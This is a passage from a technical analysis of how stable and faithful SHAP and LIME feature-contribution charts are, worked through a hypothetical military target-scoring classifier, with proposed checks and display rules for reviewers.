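| 2 of 4 | 57.5 | 12.5 | 10 | 38% |
| 3 of 4 | 63.75 | 6.25 | 10 | 25% |
| 4 of 4 | 70 | 0 | 10 | 6% |

Phone changes rank above location with one such person in the sample and below it with three. Two runs would give different orders 43 percent of the time. Every row sums to 80, so a completeness check would not catch this. With 100 people in the sample, location would rank above phone changes in only about 2 percent of runs. When there are many features, KernelSHAP also samples coalitions, which adds more randomness.

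### How often SHAP charts change

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much this matters on real data. Explanation multiplicity is their name for several valid but different explanations of the same decision. They trained five types of model, from single decision trees to neural networks, on four datasets. They then explained each test case five times, with 100 background records and a different random seed each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. (A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices.)

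The study used three main measures to compare charts from two runs. The first was distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the charts' bars. The second was the overlap between their top three features. The third was rank-biased overlap, which compares whole rankings but gives more weight to the top. The study also simulated random charts to judge what counts as a large difference. For distance, a Dirichlet model split a fixed total among the features at random. For rankings, a Mallows model made slightly shuffled copies of a shared order. The reference was the lowest average difference from these simulations, and a pair of runs exceeded it if they differed by more than that.

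By distance, the share of pairs that exceeded the reference rounded to zero. But the top three features often changed, as these results for a neural network called FT-Transformer show:

| Dataset | People | Features | Pairs of runs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

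The reference has little effect on these percentages, because replacing one of the top three features exceeds it. For distance, the reference is very lenient. By the paper's formula, it is about 12.5 points on a 100-point scale for Give Me Some Credit, while the charts from random samples were on average within about one point of a chart that used all the training records. Passing the distance test is therefore weak evidence that a ranking is stable.

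On Give Me Some Credit, even the leading feature differed in 42.9 percent of pairs, and for 68 percent of people it changed at least once across their five runs. It differed in only 4.4 percent of pairs on German Credit and 5.9 percent on Diabetes. The rate is probably higher on Give Me Some Credit because many borrowers there have several short bars of similar length, which a shift of less than a point can reorder. Only 6.7 percent of the borrowers had serious payment problems, so most people's predicted risk was probably close to the average, leaving few points to divide among the features. A man nominated as a target scores far above average, so his longest bars may well be steadier.

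But a high score does not guarantee a stable chart. One German Credit applicant had a predicted 94 percent chance of being a bad risk, yet no two of the five runs gave the same top three features. Credit history ranked anywhere from third to eleventh, and no feature made the top three in more than three runs. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features made the top three in at least four runs. Charts were generally less stable for uncertain predictions, but on Give Me Some Credit they were sometimes less stable for confident ones.

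Some methods for stabilising the chart also change its result. K-means replaces the random sample with a set of typical profiles, which makes repeated runs nearly identical. Hwang and colleagues compared charts made this way with charts that used all the training records. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed in 89 percent of comparisons, against 6 percent for ordinary random samples. They note that this isn't necessarily an error, because the typical profiles are a different baseline. But if the chart uses k-means, a note that the bars compare the man with average residents would be misleading.

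Larger samples are a safer remedy. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background sample from 100 records to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with a different top three from 49 percent to 19 percent. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) also found steadier charts with larger samples and recommends using as many records as possible, though it tested only one dataset and one model. On German Credit, about 9 to 13 percent of pairs still differed when the neural networks' charts used all 790 training records, because KernelSHAP tried at most 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions.

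The closest comparison to a target classifier with hundreds of features is a heart-rhythm dataset with 278. The leading feature differed in 34 to 38 percent of pairs, and the top three differed in 78 to 84 percent. The test data included only 84 people, but the disagreement is too large to dismiss for that reason.

### The longer history of unstable LIME charts

Researchers had already found the same problem in LIME, whose altered copies are also a random sample when there are many features. Suppose LIME explains the example score with 100 equally weighted copies. The phone bar will be roughly 20 if 40 of the copies have contact, and roughly 30 if 60 do.

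*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) traced the instability to this random sampling and proposed calling LIME stable only if repeated explanations are statistically equal. *BayLIME* (2020) found that running the model on fewer copies to save time makes the inconsistency worse. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one breast cancer case and found that the set of top features varied between runs. Its method automatically adds copies until the selection is statistically stable. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) gives each LIME or KernelSHAP bar a range that probably contains its true value, and estimates how many copies are needed to narrow that range.

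Ordinary LIME's charts can still vary between runs, according to *Regional Explanations* (2026). How much this matters depends on the task. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) ran LIME ten times per case on models of energy systems. The charts were very consistent for fault detection, but when a neural network predicted energy use, they varied more near the boundaries between building types.

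### What exact methods leave unchanged

TreeSHAP is exact, so it gives the same bars every time for a fixed tree model and a fixed set of background records. Where it applies, it is the best way to avoid sampling noise. But the bars in the four-person table are also exact, and they differ only because the samples contain different people. The analyst therefore has to keep the same background records or use all of them.

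Fixing the random seed is a poor substitute for comparing runs with different seeds. It makes the program repeat the same random draw, so the chart looks stable even if another draw could change it. The seed also may not control every random step, as Hwang and colleagues found with KernelSHAP's coalitions.

TreeSHAP explains one particular model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) note in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that TreeSHAP's guarantees do not apply across models when developers retrain.

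### Retraining the classifier

When two features always agree, as A and B do in the earlier 80A example, training can use either one, so one run may produce the model 80A and the next 80B. The scores stay the same, but the interventional bars for A and B swap.

Caraker and colleagues explain why feature rankings can be hard to reproduce in boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. When two features carry nearly the same information, a tiny numerical difference can decide which one the first tree uses. The remaining errors slightly favour the same feature, so later trees tend to choose it too. Adding trees makes this worse. In their experiments, a single model with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible ranking of any method they tested.

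A companion paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 datasets, at least one pair of correlated features swapped order in more than 10 percent of the models. A single pair was enough for a dataset to count, and the rankings averaged importance over many people. The paper's simulation of 10,000 loan applications is closer to a target review because it ranked the reasons for each applicant separately. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43.2 percent got a different top reason depending on which of 25 models was used. The simulation included five correlated income features, which made swaps likely. On real Lending Club loans, no correlated pair was unstable, because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more.

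The amount of data partly determines whether retraining matters more than rerunning the explainer. With neural networks trained on 569 breast cancer cases, retraining made 87 percent of feature pairs unstable, while drawing new background records for KernelSHAP affected 11 percent. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports a similar contrast in predictions about online students. Hwang and colleagues also found that retraining generally mattered more on their two small datasets, but rerunning the explainer did on the two large ones. This fits earlier work, described in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), in which explanations became steadier as training data grew. An army may have few well-documented members to train on, so retraining could matter a great deal for a target classifier.

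A reviewer who only wants to know what affected this classifier's output can ignore the other models that developers might have trained. But those models matter if he reads the chart as evidence about the person scored, because another training run might have put two bars in a different order.

Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete (ranking every pair). The proof is that if two equally good models rely on features A and B in opposite orders, a ranking faithful to both has to change between them. It is sensible to give up completeness and leave A and B unranked.

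Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, proposed ranking one feature above another only when all well-performing models agree. They trained five neural networks on invented data in which two features had identical roles. Four networks ranked one of the two higher, and the fifth ranked the other higher. A majority vote would have discarded the fifth network's ranking, although that network was the second most accurate. Their method did not rank these two features against each other, but it placed both above the remaining two, as all five networks did.

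Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the bars over at least 25 models. Averaging cut swaps to below 1 percent in simulations, but one pair of breast cancer features still swapped about 30 percent of the time. The averaged chart may also be wrong about the single model that gave the man his 90. Because Shapley values are linear, the averaged chart is exactly the chart for a classifier that averages the models' scores, so an army that wants the steadier chart should also use the averaged score.

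Keeping several models can also reveal disagreement about whether the man reaches the threshold at all. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) describes groups of ten models that give no answer when their agreement is too weak, which happened in 1 to 5 percent of cases on most datasets. In target review, a person should not be nominated if the models give no answer.

### Nearly identical people

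Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched for tiny changes to an input that would alter its explanation as much as possible, and measured the change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. LIME and SHAP explanations were steady for a simple linear model but varied considerably for a neural network. In one photograph of a dog, an almost invisible change moved the predicted probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different heat map. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes similar findings by Ghorbani and colleagues. Many of these examples come from a deliberate search for the worst case, so they don't show how much explanations usually vary.

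Sometimes the chart should change. Suppose P in the example score becomes 1 when a man has used at least four phones in a year. Two men both have contact and the location pattern, but one has used three phones and scores 40, while the other has used four and scores 90. If their charts looked alike, the reviewer would not see that one extra phone had put the second man on the list. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an explanation for debugging a model should probably include such quirks, while one meant to give insight into the outside world should be at least as steady as the model.

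*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) later proved a limit on how fast the bars can change for SmoothGrad and a version of LIME. The limit is looser when the model is steep or the neighbourhood is narrow. This is awkward for a reviewer, because with a narrow neighbourhood LIME's phone bar came closest to the 50 points the man would actually lose.

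One check is to change each count in the man's file by one, then recompute the score and chart. If the score barely changes but the bars change a lot, technical staff should find out why before anyone relies on the chart.

### Reruns, ranges and withheld rankings

Five reruns are enough to reveal a serious problem but too few to give a reliable range. A sixth run has a one in three chance of falling outside the range of the first five. After 20 runs, that chance falls to about one in ten for the next run. The largest test by Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours for 9,000 people on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. At that speed, 20 runs for one person would take a little over three minutes.

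For each run, the software should save the model version, the man's file, the background records, the seeds, the number of coalitions and the length of every bar. Analysts can then compare two features within each run, which is better than checking whether their ranges overlap across runs. If one bar varies from 20 to 30 and another from 15 to 25, the ranges overlap, but the first bar may still be five points longer every time. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes the same problem for uncertainty in a tree model's outputs, and recommends testing the difference between two bars directly and grouping features into tiers when their full order is unclear.

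For the four-person samples, a chart with ranges might look like this:

```
Average of 20 runs, each with 4 records drawn at random

Contact with a listed person   +57.5   (45 to 70)

Not ranked against each other:
  Frequent phone changes       +12.5   (0 to 25)
  Location pattern             +10.0   (10 in every run)
```

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula for the sample size needed to separate two bars. At the usual 5 percent error level, it is:

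```
sample size = (1.96 / gap between the bars)²
              × (variance of one bar + variance of the other)
```

The variances are those of bars computed from a single randomly drawn record. Here the gap between the bars is 2.5 points. The phone bar computed from one record is either 0 or 25, so its variance is 156.25, and the location bar never varies. The formula gives about 96 records. About half of all samples of that size would still fail to separate the bars. With 200 records, about four samples in five would separate them.

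If the bars are still too close to rank when the computing budget runs out, their software returns "Failed to verify". On German Credit, it failed to confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the applicants they tested. Rankings could therefore often be withheld in target review.

To check whether two bars keep their order when the model is retrained, Caraker and colleagues suggest training five models and dividing the average difference between the bars by its standard error. They treat a ratio of 1.96 or more as stable. This threshold seems too lenient, because by their own formula a pair that just passes would still swap order in about 19 percent of retrained models. Reducing that to 5 percent would require a ratio of about 3.7.

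The table below lists rules for what to print, based on these checks. The cutoff of 19 runs is a suggestion, and an army could reasonably choose a stricter one.

| Result of the checks | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Two features keep the same order in at least 19 of 20 runs | Both bars in that order, with their ranges |
| Their order changes more often | Both bars, marked as unranked |
| No feature is reliably first | An unranked list of records to check |
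| The order changes when developers retrain the model | A note that the order holds only for this version |
| Retrained models disagree about the threshold | No nomination from the score |

A reviewer can check the phone record while the ranking is withheld. Rerunning the same classifier without the phone changes involves no random sampling, so the score is 40 every time.

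## Testing whether the bars match what the model does

A chart that comes out the same every time can still mislead a reviewer about the classifier. Researchers call a chart faithful if what it implies about a model is true of that model. The simplest check is to compare each bar with the result of a rerun test. For the man who scores 90, the results are:

| Record removed | New score | Points lost | Bar in the chart |
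|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a listed person | 20 | 70 | 45 |
| Frequent phone changes | 40 | 50 | 25 |
| Location pattern | 80 | 10 | 10 |

Only the location bar matches the loss. Each of the other two bars is 25 points shorter, because it includes only half of the 50-point joint effect.

### One chart, three classifiers

As an earlier comparison showed, a classifier with no joint effect can give the man the same score and chart as the example score. The next table adds a third classifier, in which contact and phone changes overlap. All three give him 90 points and, with an all-zero baseline, bars of 45, 25 and 10:

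| | Example score | No joint effect | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 10 + 20C + 10L + 50CP | 10 + 45C + 10L + 25P | 10 + 70C + 10L + 50P − 50CP |
| Score without contact | 20 | 45 | 70 |
| Score without phone changes | 40 | 65 | 90 |
| Score without location | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Score without contact or phone changes | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In the overlapping classifier, contact alone adds 70 points and phone changes alone add 50, but the two together still add only 70.

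If the phone record is wrong, the man's correct score could therefore be 40, 65 or 90, and the chart doesn't show which.

The overlapping column also shows why reruns have to include removing records in pairs, since removing one at a time never brings the man's score below 60. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) describes the same problem in medical triage, where either of two warning signs may be enough for an urgent rating. The bars are useful here because they attribute part of the score to both records, which is a reason to try removing them together.

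### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem affects SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other method that is both complete and linear. Completeness has the same meaning as before. Linearity, in their definition, concerns classifiers that simply add up separate points for each feature. Each bar must then depend only on that feature's own points. Together, the two properties leave only one possible bar for such a classifier:

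```
bar = points for the man's value − average points for the comparison people
```

They treat reading a chart as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the bars and has to choose between two descriptions of how the classifier behaves near the man's real record, such as "one more phone would raise his score" and "one more phone would lower it". Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first description when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the user switches to the second when that one is true. Both are worst-case figures over all the classifiers that fit the description. The main theorem sets a limit on every possible way of reading the bars:

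```
specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1
```

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. So does a user who ignores the chart and always picks the first description, with 1 and 0.

The theorem assumes that the feature can take a range of values around the man's own, and that some of the comparison people lie outside that range. It also assumes a type of model that can follow the patterns in question near the man and straight lines elsewhere, as neural networks of ordinary size can.

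A small example shows why the result holds. Suppose the man used four phones in the past year and everyone in the comparison group used one. The table shows the points that three invented classifiers give for the number of phones:

| Classifier | 1 phone (comparison group) | 3 phones | 4 phones (the man) | 5 phones | Phone bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | +20 |
| Y | 10 | 40 | 30 | 20 | +20 |
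| Z | 30 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0 |

X and Y give the same bar, although one more phone adds 10 points under X and subtracts 10 under Y. X and Z give the same scores to men with three to five phones, but Z's bar is zero. The proof works the same way for any pair of patterns near the man. It keeps each classifier the same near him and changes it further away, where the comparison people are, until the two bars are equal.

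Classifier Z also shows that reading a zero bar as "no effect" can be a mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

### How the methods did on eight datasets

A worst-case theorem does not show whether the failures are common. Bilodeau and colleagues first considered a family of simple one-feature formulas with a randomly chosen coefficient. For any complete and linear method, the bar's sign did not match the model's local direction between 25 and 50 percent of the time.

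They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, proteins and the age of shellfish, and three were sets of images. The networks were reasonably good, with accuracy between 80 and 100 percent on the seven classification tasks. For 20 test cases per network, the researchers moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction and recorded the output. This gave them the right answers to two questions:

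- Does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it does?
- Does the output vary more with this feature than with 80 percent of the others?

The tests used 40 cutoffs for turning bar lengths into answers. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because the questions were about small changes and the networks had learned fairly simple patterns. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

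The experiments on the eight datasets left out categorical features and tested small changes, but a reviewer usually wants to know what happens if a whole record is wrong. For yes-or-no records, the three classifiers that share one chart are therefore more direct evidence than those experiments.

### Where the theorems stop

If a classifier only adds up weighted features, all the standard methods recover its behaviour exactly. The theorem also doesn't apply to anyone who knows enough about the model to rule out the awkward cases. For example, an analyst who knows that a score has no joint effects can use a chart with an all-zero baseline to read how much the score would drop without each yes-or-no record. But that knowledge has to come from the developers or tests, because the bars don't show it.

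For a sufficiently small change, the plain gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even for such small changes, since their bars still depend on comparison people whose feature values may be very different. The theorem's worst-case test is also strict, because a way of reading bars that worked for 99 percent of trained classifiers would still not pass if it failed completely on the rest. This strictness seems partly justified in target review, because a reviewer cannot tell from the chart which kind of classifier produced it.

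Bilodeau and colleagues also work out how many model runs it takes to answer a question directly. In their example, the question is whether a 5 percent change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1 percent. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect such sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. At a thousandth of a second per run, that takes 20 seconds. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so the search would soon become impractical. For a yes-or-no record, one run is enough to answer the question exactly.

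### Long bars for irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, object to Shapley bars on different grounds. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to one of the smallest sets of features that guarantee a result, whatever values the other features take. In the example score, contact and phone changes together guarantee at least 80 points, so the man reaches 60 regardless of his location data. Neither is enough alone, so both are relevant to his nomination. Location is irrelevant, even though it has a bar of 10.

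An irrelevant feature can even have the longest bar. One of their examples is a classifier with four yes-or-no features, which answers 1 only if feature 1 is absent and exactly one of the other three is present. For a case with none of the four, the answer is 0. Adding feature 1 leaves the answer at 0, so feature 1 is irrelevant here, whereas adding any one of the others changes it to 1. Yet with all 16 possible cases as the baseline, feature 1 has a bar of 0.17 and the others have bars of −0.12 each. Feature 1 has the longest bar because it affects the answer in other cases. Learning only that it is absent doubles the chance of a 1, from 3 in 16 to 3 in 8.

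The study checked all 65,534 possible classifiers of this size, leaving out the two that always give the same answer. In 61.7 percent, at least one case had an irrelevant feature with a longer bar than a relevant one. That figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because a classifier counts even if only one of its 16 cases is affected. By the study's own figures, the problem affects about 10 percent of individual cases, and an irrelevant feature has the longest bar in only 0.16 percent. Most of these classifiers are also arbitrary lists of answers that training would be unlikely to produce. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals exist for any number of yes-or-no features, but not that they are common in trained models.

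Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a simpler example with two features. Rescaled to look like a target score, it is:

| Feature A | Feature B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80 |
| 1 | 0 | 80 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 |

Suppose a quarter of the comparison people are in each row, so the average score is 70, and the man has both features. The average is 80 among people with A and 90 among people with B. Adding A first therefore raises the expected score from 70 to 80, while adding it after B lowers the score from 90 to 80. A's bar is the average of +10 and −10, which is zero, and B's bar is 10. But this man scores 80 with or without B, and removing A would change his score to 100. Létoffé and colleagues show that the same thing can happen in models whose output changes smoothly, so the problem isn't limited to yes-or-no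 features.

### Replies to the irrelevant-feature argument

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that even if Shapley values and relevance measure different things, it is hard to see what the values could mean that would not mislead people. It also cites Štrumbelj and Kononenko's early claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

The reply seems right about the mathematics, because the dummy axiom applies to the value function, and B changes that function's value when the program doesn't yet have A. But a reviewer would probably take a zero bar to mean that the record made no difference to this man, so the critics are right about how readers would understand the chart.

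Relevance also depends on the question. In the two-feature table, B is irrelevant to the exact score of 80. But either A or B alone guarantees that the man reaches 60, so both are relevant to whether he does, and a reviewer would have good reason to check B.

Another defence, quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, is that SHAP has contributed to discoveries in science, engineering and business, and that Lundberg and Lee's paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues respond that popularity is no substitute for rigour. Citations are weak evidence. Real discoveries show that the bars can help people decide what to investigate, but not that a bar tells a reviewer what would happen to the score without a particular record.

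In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé now argue for keeping Shapley values but defining the scores differently. Their new value function is 1 if the known features guarantee the result and 0 if they don't. When the result in question is whether the man reaches 60, contact and phone changes each get half the credit and location gets none. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) reports that other researchers have proposed their own replacements, some based on measures of voting power.

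Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from their version, nuSHAP, with those from ordinary SHAP on 11 datasets. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average agreement was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and 0.70 on another small one, but at most about 0.2 on several larger ones and zero on images of handwritten digits. Their summary, "essentially no correlation", therefore doesn't fit all the datasets. The low figures show that the choice of value function matters a great deal, but they aren't evidence that reviewers would do better with nuSHAP. For complex models, the program also checks its guarantees only against a sample of cases.

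### Scoring a chart for faithfulness

Developers often want a single number for how faithful a chart is. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses eight such measures. Some rate a chart higher if removing its top features lowers the model's score, and others if keeping only those features preserves it. A few compare bar lengths with actual changes in the score.

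These aims can conflict even in the example score. The standard chart and the earlier chart of the man's rank in the population both put contact first, but the rank chart puts location ahead of phone changes. The next table tests both orders on the displayed score, with removed features set to 0:

| Measure | What the program does | Standard chart | Rank chart | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
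| Comprehensiveness | Removes the top two features and records the drop; larger is better | 70 | 80 | Rank chart |
| Sufficiency | Keeps only the top two and records the drop; smaller is better | 10 | 50 | Standard chart |
| Deletion | Removes features from the top down and averages the scores; lower is better | 35 | 32.5 | Rank chart |
| Insertion | Starts with no features, adds them from the top down and averages the scores; higher is better | 52.5 | 42.5 | Standard chart |

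The rank chart scores better on comprehensiveness because phone changes add nothing to the score once contact is removed, so also removing location lowers the score more. The standard chart scores better on sufficiency because contact and phone changes alone keep the man's score at 80, while contact and location alone keep it at only 40. A developer could make either chart look better by truthfully reporting two measures and leaving out the others.

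All four measures use only the order of the bars, so they can't distinguish a phone bar of 25 from one of 50. Infidelity does use the lengths. It adds up the bars of the removed features, compares the total with the actual drop and averages the squared errors. The result depends on which removals the analyst includes. The next table compares the standard chart with one that shows the drops from the rerun test:

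| Removals tested | Standard chart: 45, 25, 10 | Rerun drops: 70, 50, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each record alone | 417 | 0 |
| Every possible combination of records | 357 | 714 |

Lower values are better, so the rerun drops are perfect when only one record is wrong. They do worse than the standard chart across all combinations because adding the drops counts the joint effect twice.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any one of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations in the opposite order from the others. They think the measures disagree because a bar can stand for several claims, and that a tester can choose which claim to test only by knowing what the explanation is for.

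They illustrate this with American lenders, who must give people the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 points of risk only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a letter with two reasons would list missed payments and enquiries instead. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the risk by 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

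The reviewer has much the same problem with the handset register. For target review, the most relevant claim is how the score would change if a particular record were wrong, so it makes sense to test that directly. A good result on a general measure is weaker evidence, and whether these measures predict better human decisions is a separate question.

### The replacement values behind the measures

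To remove a feature, a program has to put another value in its place, so the measures also depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose the program fills in missing features from the earlier comparison man, who changes phones often but has no contact or location match. Insertion now gives 65 for the standard chart and 67.5 for the rank chart, reversing the earlier result even though the classifier, the man being scored and the two charts are the same as before.

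This can make a test circular. A chart that uses that comparison man as its baseline shows no bar for phone changes, and a test that substitutes his values finds that removing phone changes has no effect on the score. Their agreement shows only that the chart and the test share a baseline.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 explanation methods on image models, using over 2,000 photographs. They changed only what replaced the deleted pixels, such as black, noise or the average colour, and the methods' ranking on the deletion test varied widely. Picard and colleagues also proved that the best method can change with the replacement even for a model that only adds up weighted features.

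Which chart does better on a test can depend on how the test changes the features. Suppose a score adds 2 points per phone and 5 points per listed contact, and a man has ten phones and two listed contacts. Setting each count to zero removes 20 points for phones and 10 for contacts, so a chart that ranks phones first does better. Changing each count by 1 moves the score by 2 points for phones and 5 for contacts, so a chart that ranks contacts first does better.

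Insertion gave steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues distrust that stability. About 80 percent of the insertion score came from images very unlike the model's training images, because the test starts with an image made entirely of replacement content. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the images realistic. With most of them, the model identified an object with high confidence even when the image contained only the replacement.

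The evidence comes from photographs, but a table of records is easier to handle because some replacements have a clear meaning. For example, changing a wrong phone entry to "does not change phones often" produces a record of a person who could exist, while setting every feature in a large file to zero may describe someone who could not.

### Tests with a known answer

A randomisation check tests whether a chart depends on the classifier at all. Picard and colleagues describe the original version, in which researchers gradually replaced a model's weights with random ones and checked whether the explanation changed. The researchers also trained models on shuffled labels, which left nothing real to learn.

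This check is useful for heat maps but easy to pass. Exact Shapley bars depend on the classifier's outputs, so they would normally change if its weights changed. The three classifiers with different rerun scores would still get the same chart.

A harder test is to plant a rule in the model so that the right explanation is known in advance. Delaunay did this for language models that read a record and return probabilities without writing any text. The test had 86 cases with hidden triggers, some needing two words together and others needing only one of two. For triggers where either word was enough, KernelSHAP identified the right pair in 57 to 82 percent of cases when it divided the probability, and in 89 to 100 percent when it divided the log-odds. The log-odds worked better because they don't flatten out near 100 percent as probabilities do.

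Planting a known rule in a model seems the best way to test charting software before anyone relies on it, because testers can check the bars against the rule rather than against another explanation method. But software that passes on simple rules may still fail on a classifier with hundreds of interacting features.

### A test plan

Technical staff could run the following tests before a chart goes on a reviewer's screen, and repeat them whenever developers retrain the classifier:

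1. Write down what a reviewer may conclude from a bar. If the intended meaning is "points he would lose without this record", compare the bars with rerun scores. If it is "his share of the difference from an average resident", say so on the screen.
2. Run the software on planted rules, including the three classifiers with bars of 45, 25 and 10. The screen as a whole, with any rerun scores it shows, must let a reader tell them apart.
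3. Replace the classifier's weights with random ones. If the chart barely changes, do not use the method.
4. Take several hundred past nominations and rerun each one without each record that has a bar. Count how often the score minus the bar falls on a different side of the threshold from the rerun score. In the example this happens only for the phone record.
5. Remove records in pairs as well, and all the features from one report together. Count the nominations that survive every single removal but fail when two records go.
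6. Repeat the reruns with each plausible replacement, such as a corrected value and a missing entry. If they put the man on different sides of the threshold, show both scores.
7. If developers report deletion, insertion or a similar measure, require the replacement values and the results on the other measures too.

An army would have to decide how many disagreements to accept in step 4. For a chart that people use to judge whether someone stays over the threshold, even a few percent seems too many, particularly since the screen can simply show the rerun scores:

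```
Target score 90. Threshold 60.

                               Bar    Score without this record
Contact with a listed person   +45    20   below threshold
Frequent phone changes         +25    40   below threshold
Location pattern               +10    80   above threshold

Contact and phone changes together keep the score at 80 or more,
whatever the location data show.
```

The last sentence is the kind of guarantee that Marques-Silva and Huang look for. With three yes-or-no features, the program can check it by trying every possibility. For some kinds of classifier, logic software can check it even when there are many features. Otherwise the program can check it only against a sample of records, and the screen should replace "whatever the location data show" with the number of records checked.

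## Finding out who can change the chart without changing the score

The tests described so far are useful only if the people running them want to know the answer. A bank that refuses a loan may have to explain the refusal to an applicant who could sue, so it benefits from an explanation that nobody can contest. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues call a situation adversarial when the people giving an explanation and the people receiving it have opposing interests. They argue that the usual explanation methods are unreliable in such situations because the people giving the explanation have too much freedom.

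People can overlook this conflict. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts to judge explanations under European data protection law. The experts raised no concerns about conflicting interests in the questionnaire. In interviews, they leaned slightly towards seeing no conflict, although one participant saw "conflicts in many dimensions".

A man with a target score never sees his chart, so he can't contest it the way a loan applicant can argue with the bank. Only the reviewer can contest it for him, and the reviewer usually works for the same army as the unit that nominated him as a target.

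### Four choices that leave the score alone

Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that can change an explanation without changing the decision. The table applies them to the man who scores 90, using calculations from earlier sections:

| Choice | Two versions that someone could defend | Phone bar |
|---|---|---|
| Method | SHAP with an all-zero baseline, or the plain gradient | 25 or 50 |
| Settings | LIME with a width of 45, or of 0.5 | 25 or 49 |
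| The model's answers away from real cases | With two contact features from one report, the classifier requires both or accepts either | 17 or 33 |
| Reference data | A comparison man with none of the traits, or one who also changes phones often | 25 or 0 |

He scores 90 in every version and would score 40 without the phone changes. The third choice affects only the chart, because the two contact features always agree in real records.

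Bordt and colleagues found similar effects in trained models. For one person in a US income dataset, SHAP gave age a fairly long bar, while a method based on counterfactuals put capital gains first. On diabetes data, two types of model agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their SHAP charts could differ even when both gave a patient the same prediction. On breast cancer data, the charts of a classifier with 96 percent accuracy were hard to tell from those of one trained on random labels.

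### Why honest and convenient charts look alike

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered a decision, such as a higher income. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies an imaginary supplier who generates several such explanations and reports one. The supplier claims to choose the one that changes the fewest features, but secretly avoids any that mention sex, relationship or marital status.

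An auditor who reran the supplier's code on real income data would have found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases. In the first 100, eight of the reported explanations were worse by the supplier's own standard than an explanation it had withheld. At that rate, a random sample of 10 cases would miss the selective reporting 43 percent of the time, and a sample of 50 would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. Average quality did not reveal it either, since runs that avoided the sensitive features did better on the stated standard than runs that could use them in 25 of 100 comparisons.

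The study does not cover contribution charts, but they have the same weakness. Hwang and colleagues found that rerunning SHAP often changes the top features. In the earlier example with four background records, one run in 16 draws only people who change phones often, so the chart has no bar for phone changes. Someone who runs the program 20 times has a 72 percent chance of getting at least one such chart. If they save that run's seed and delete the others, an auditor who repeats the run will get the same chart and see nothing wrong.

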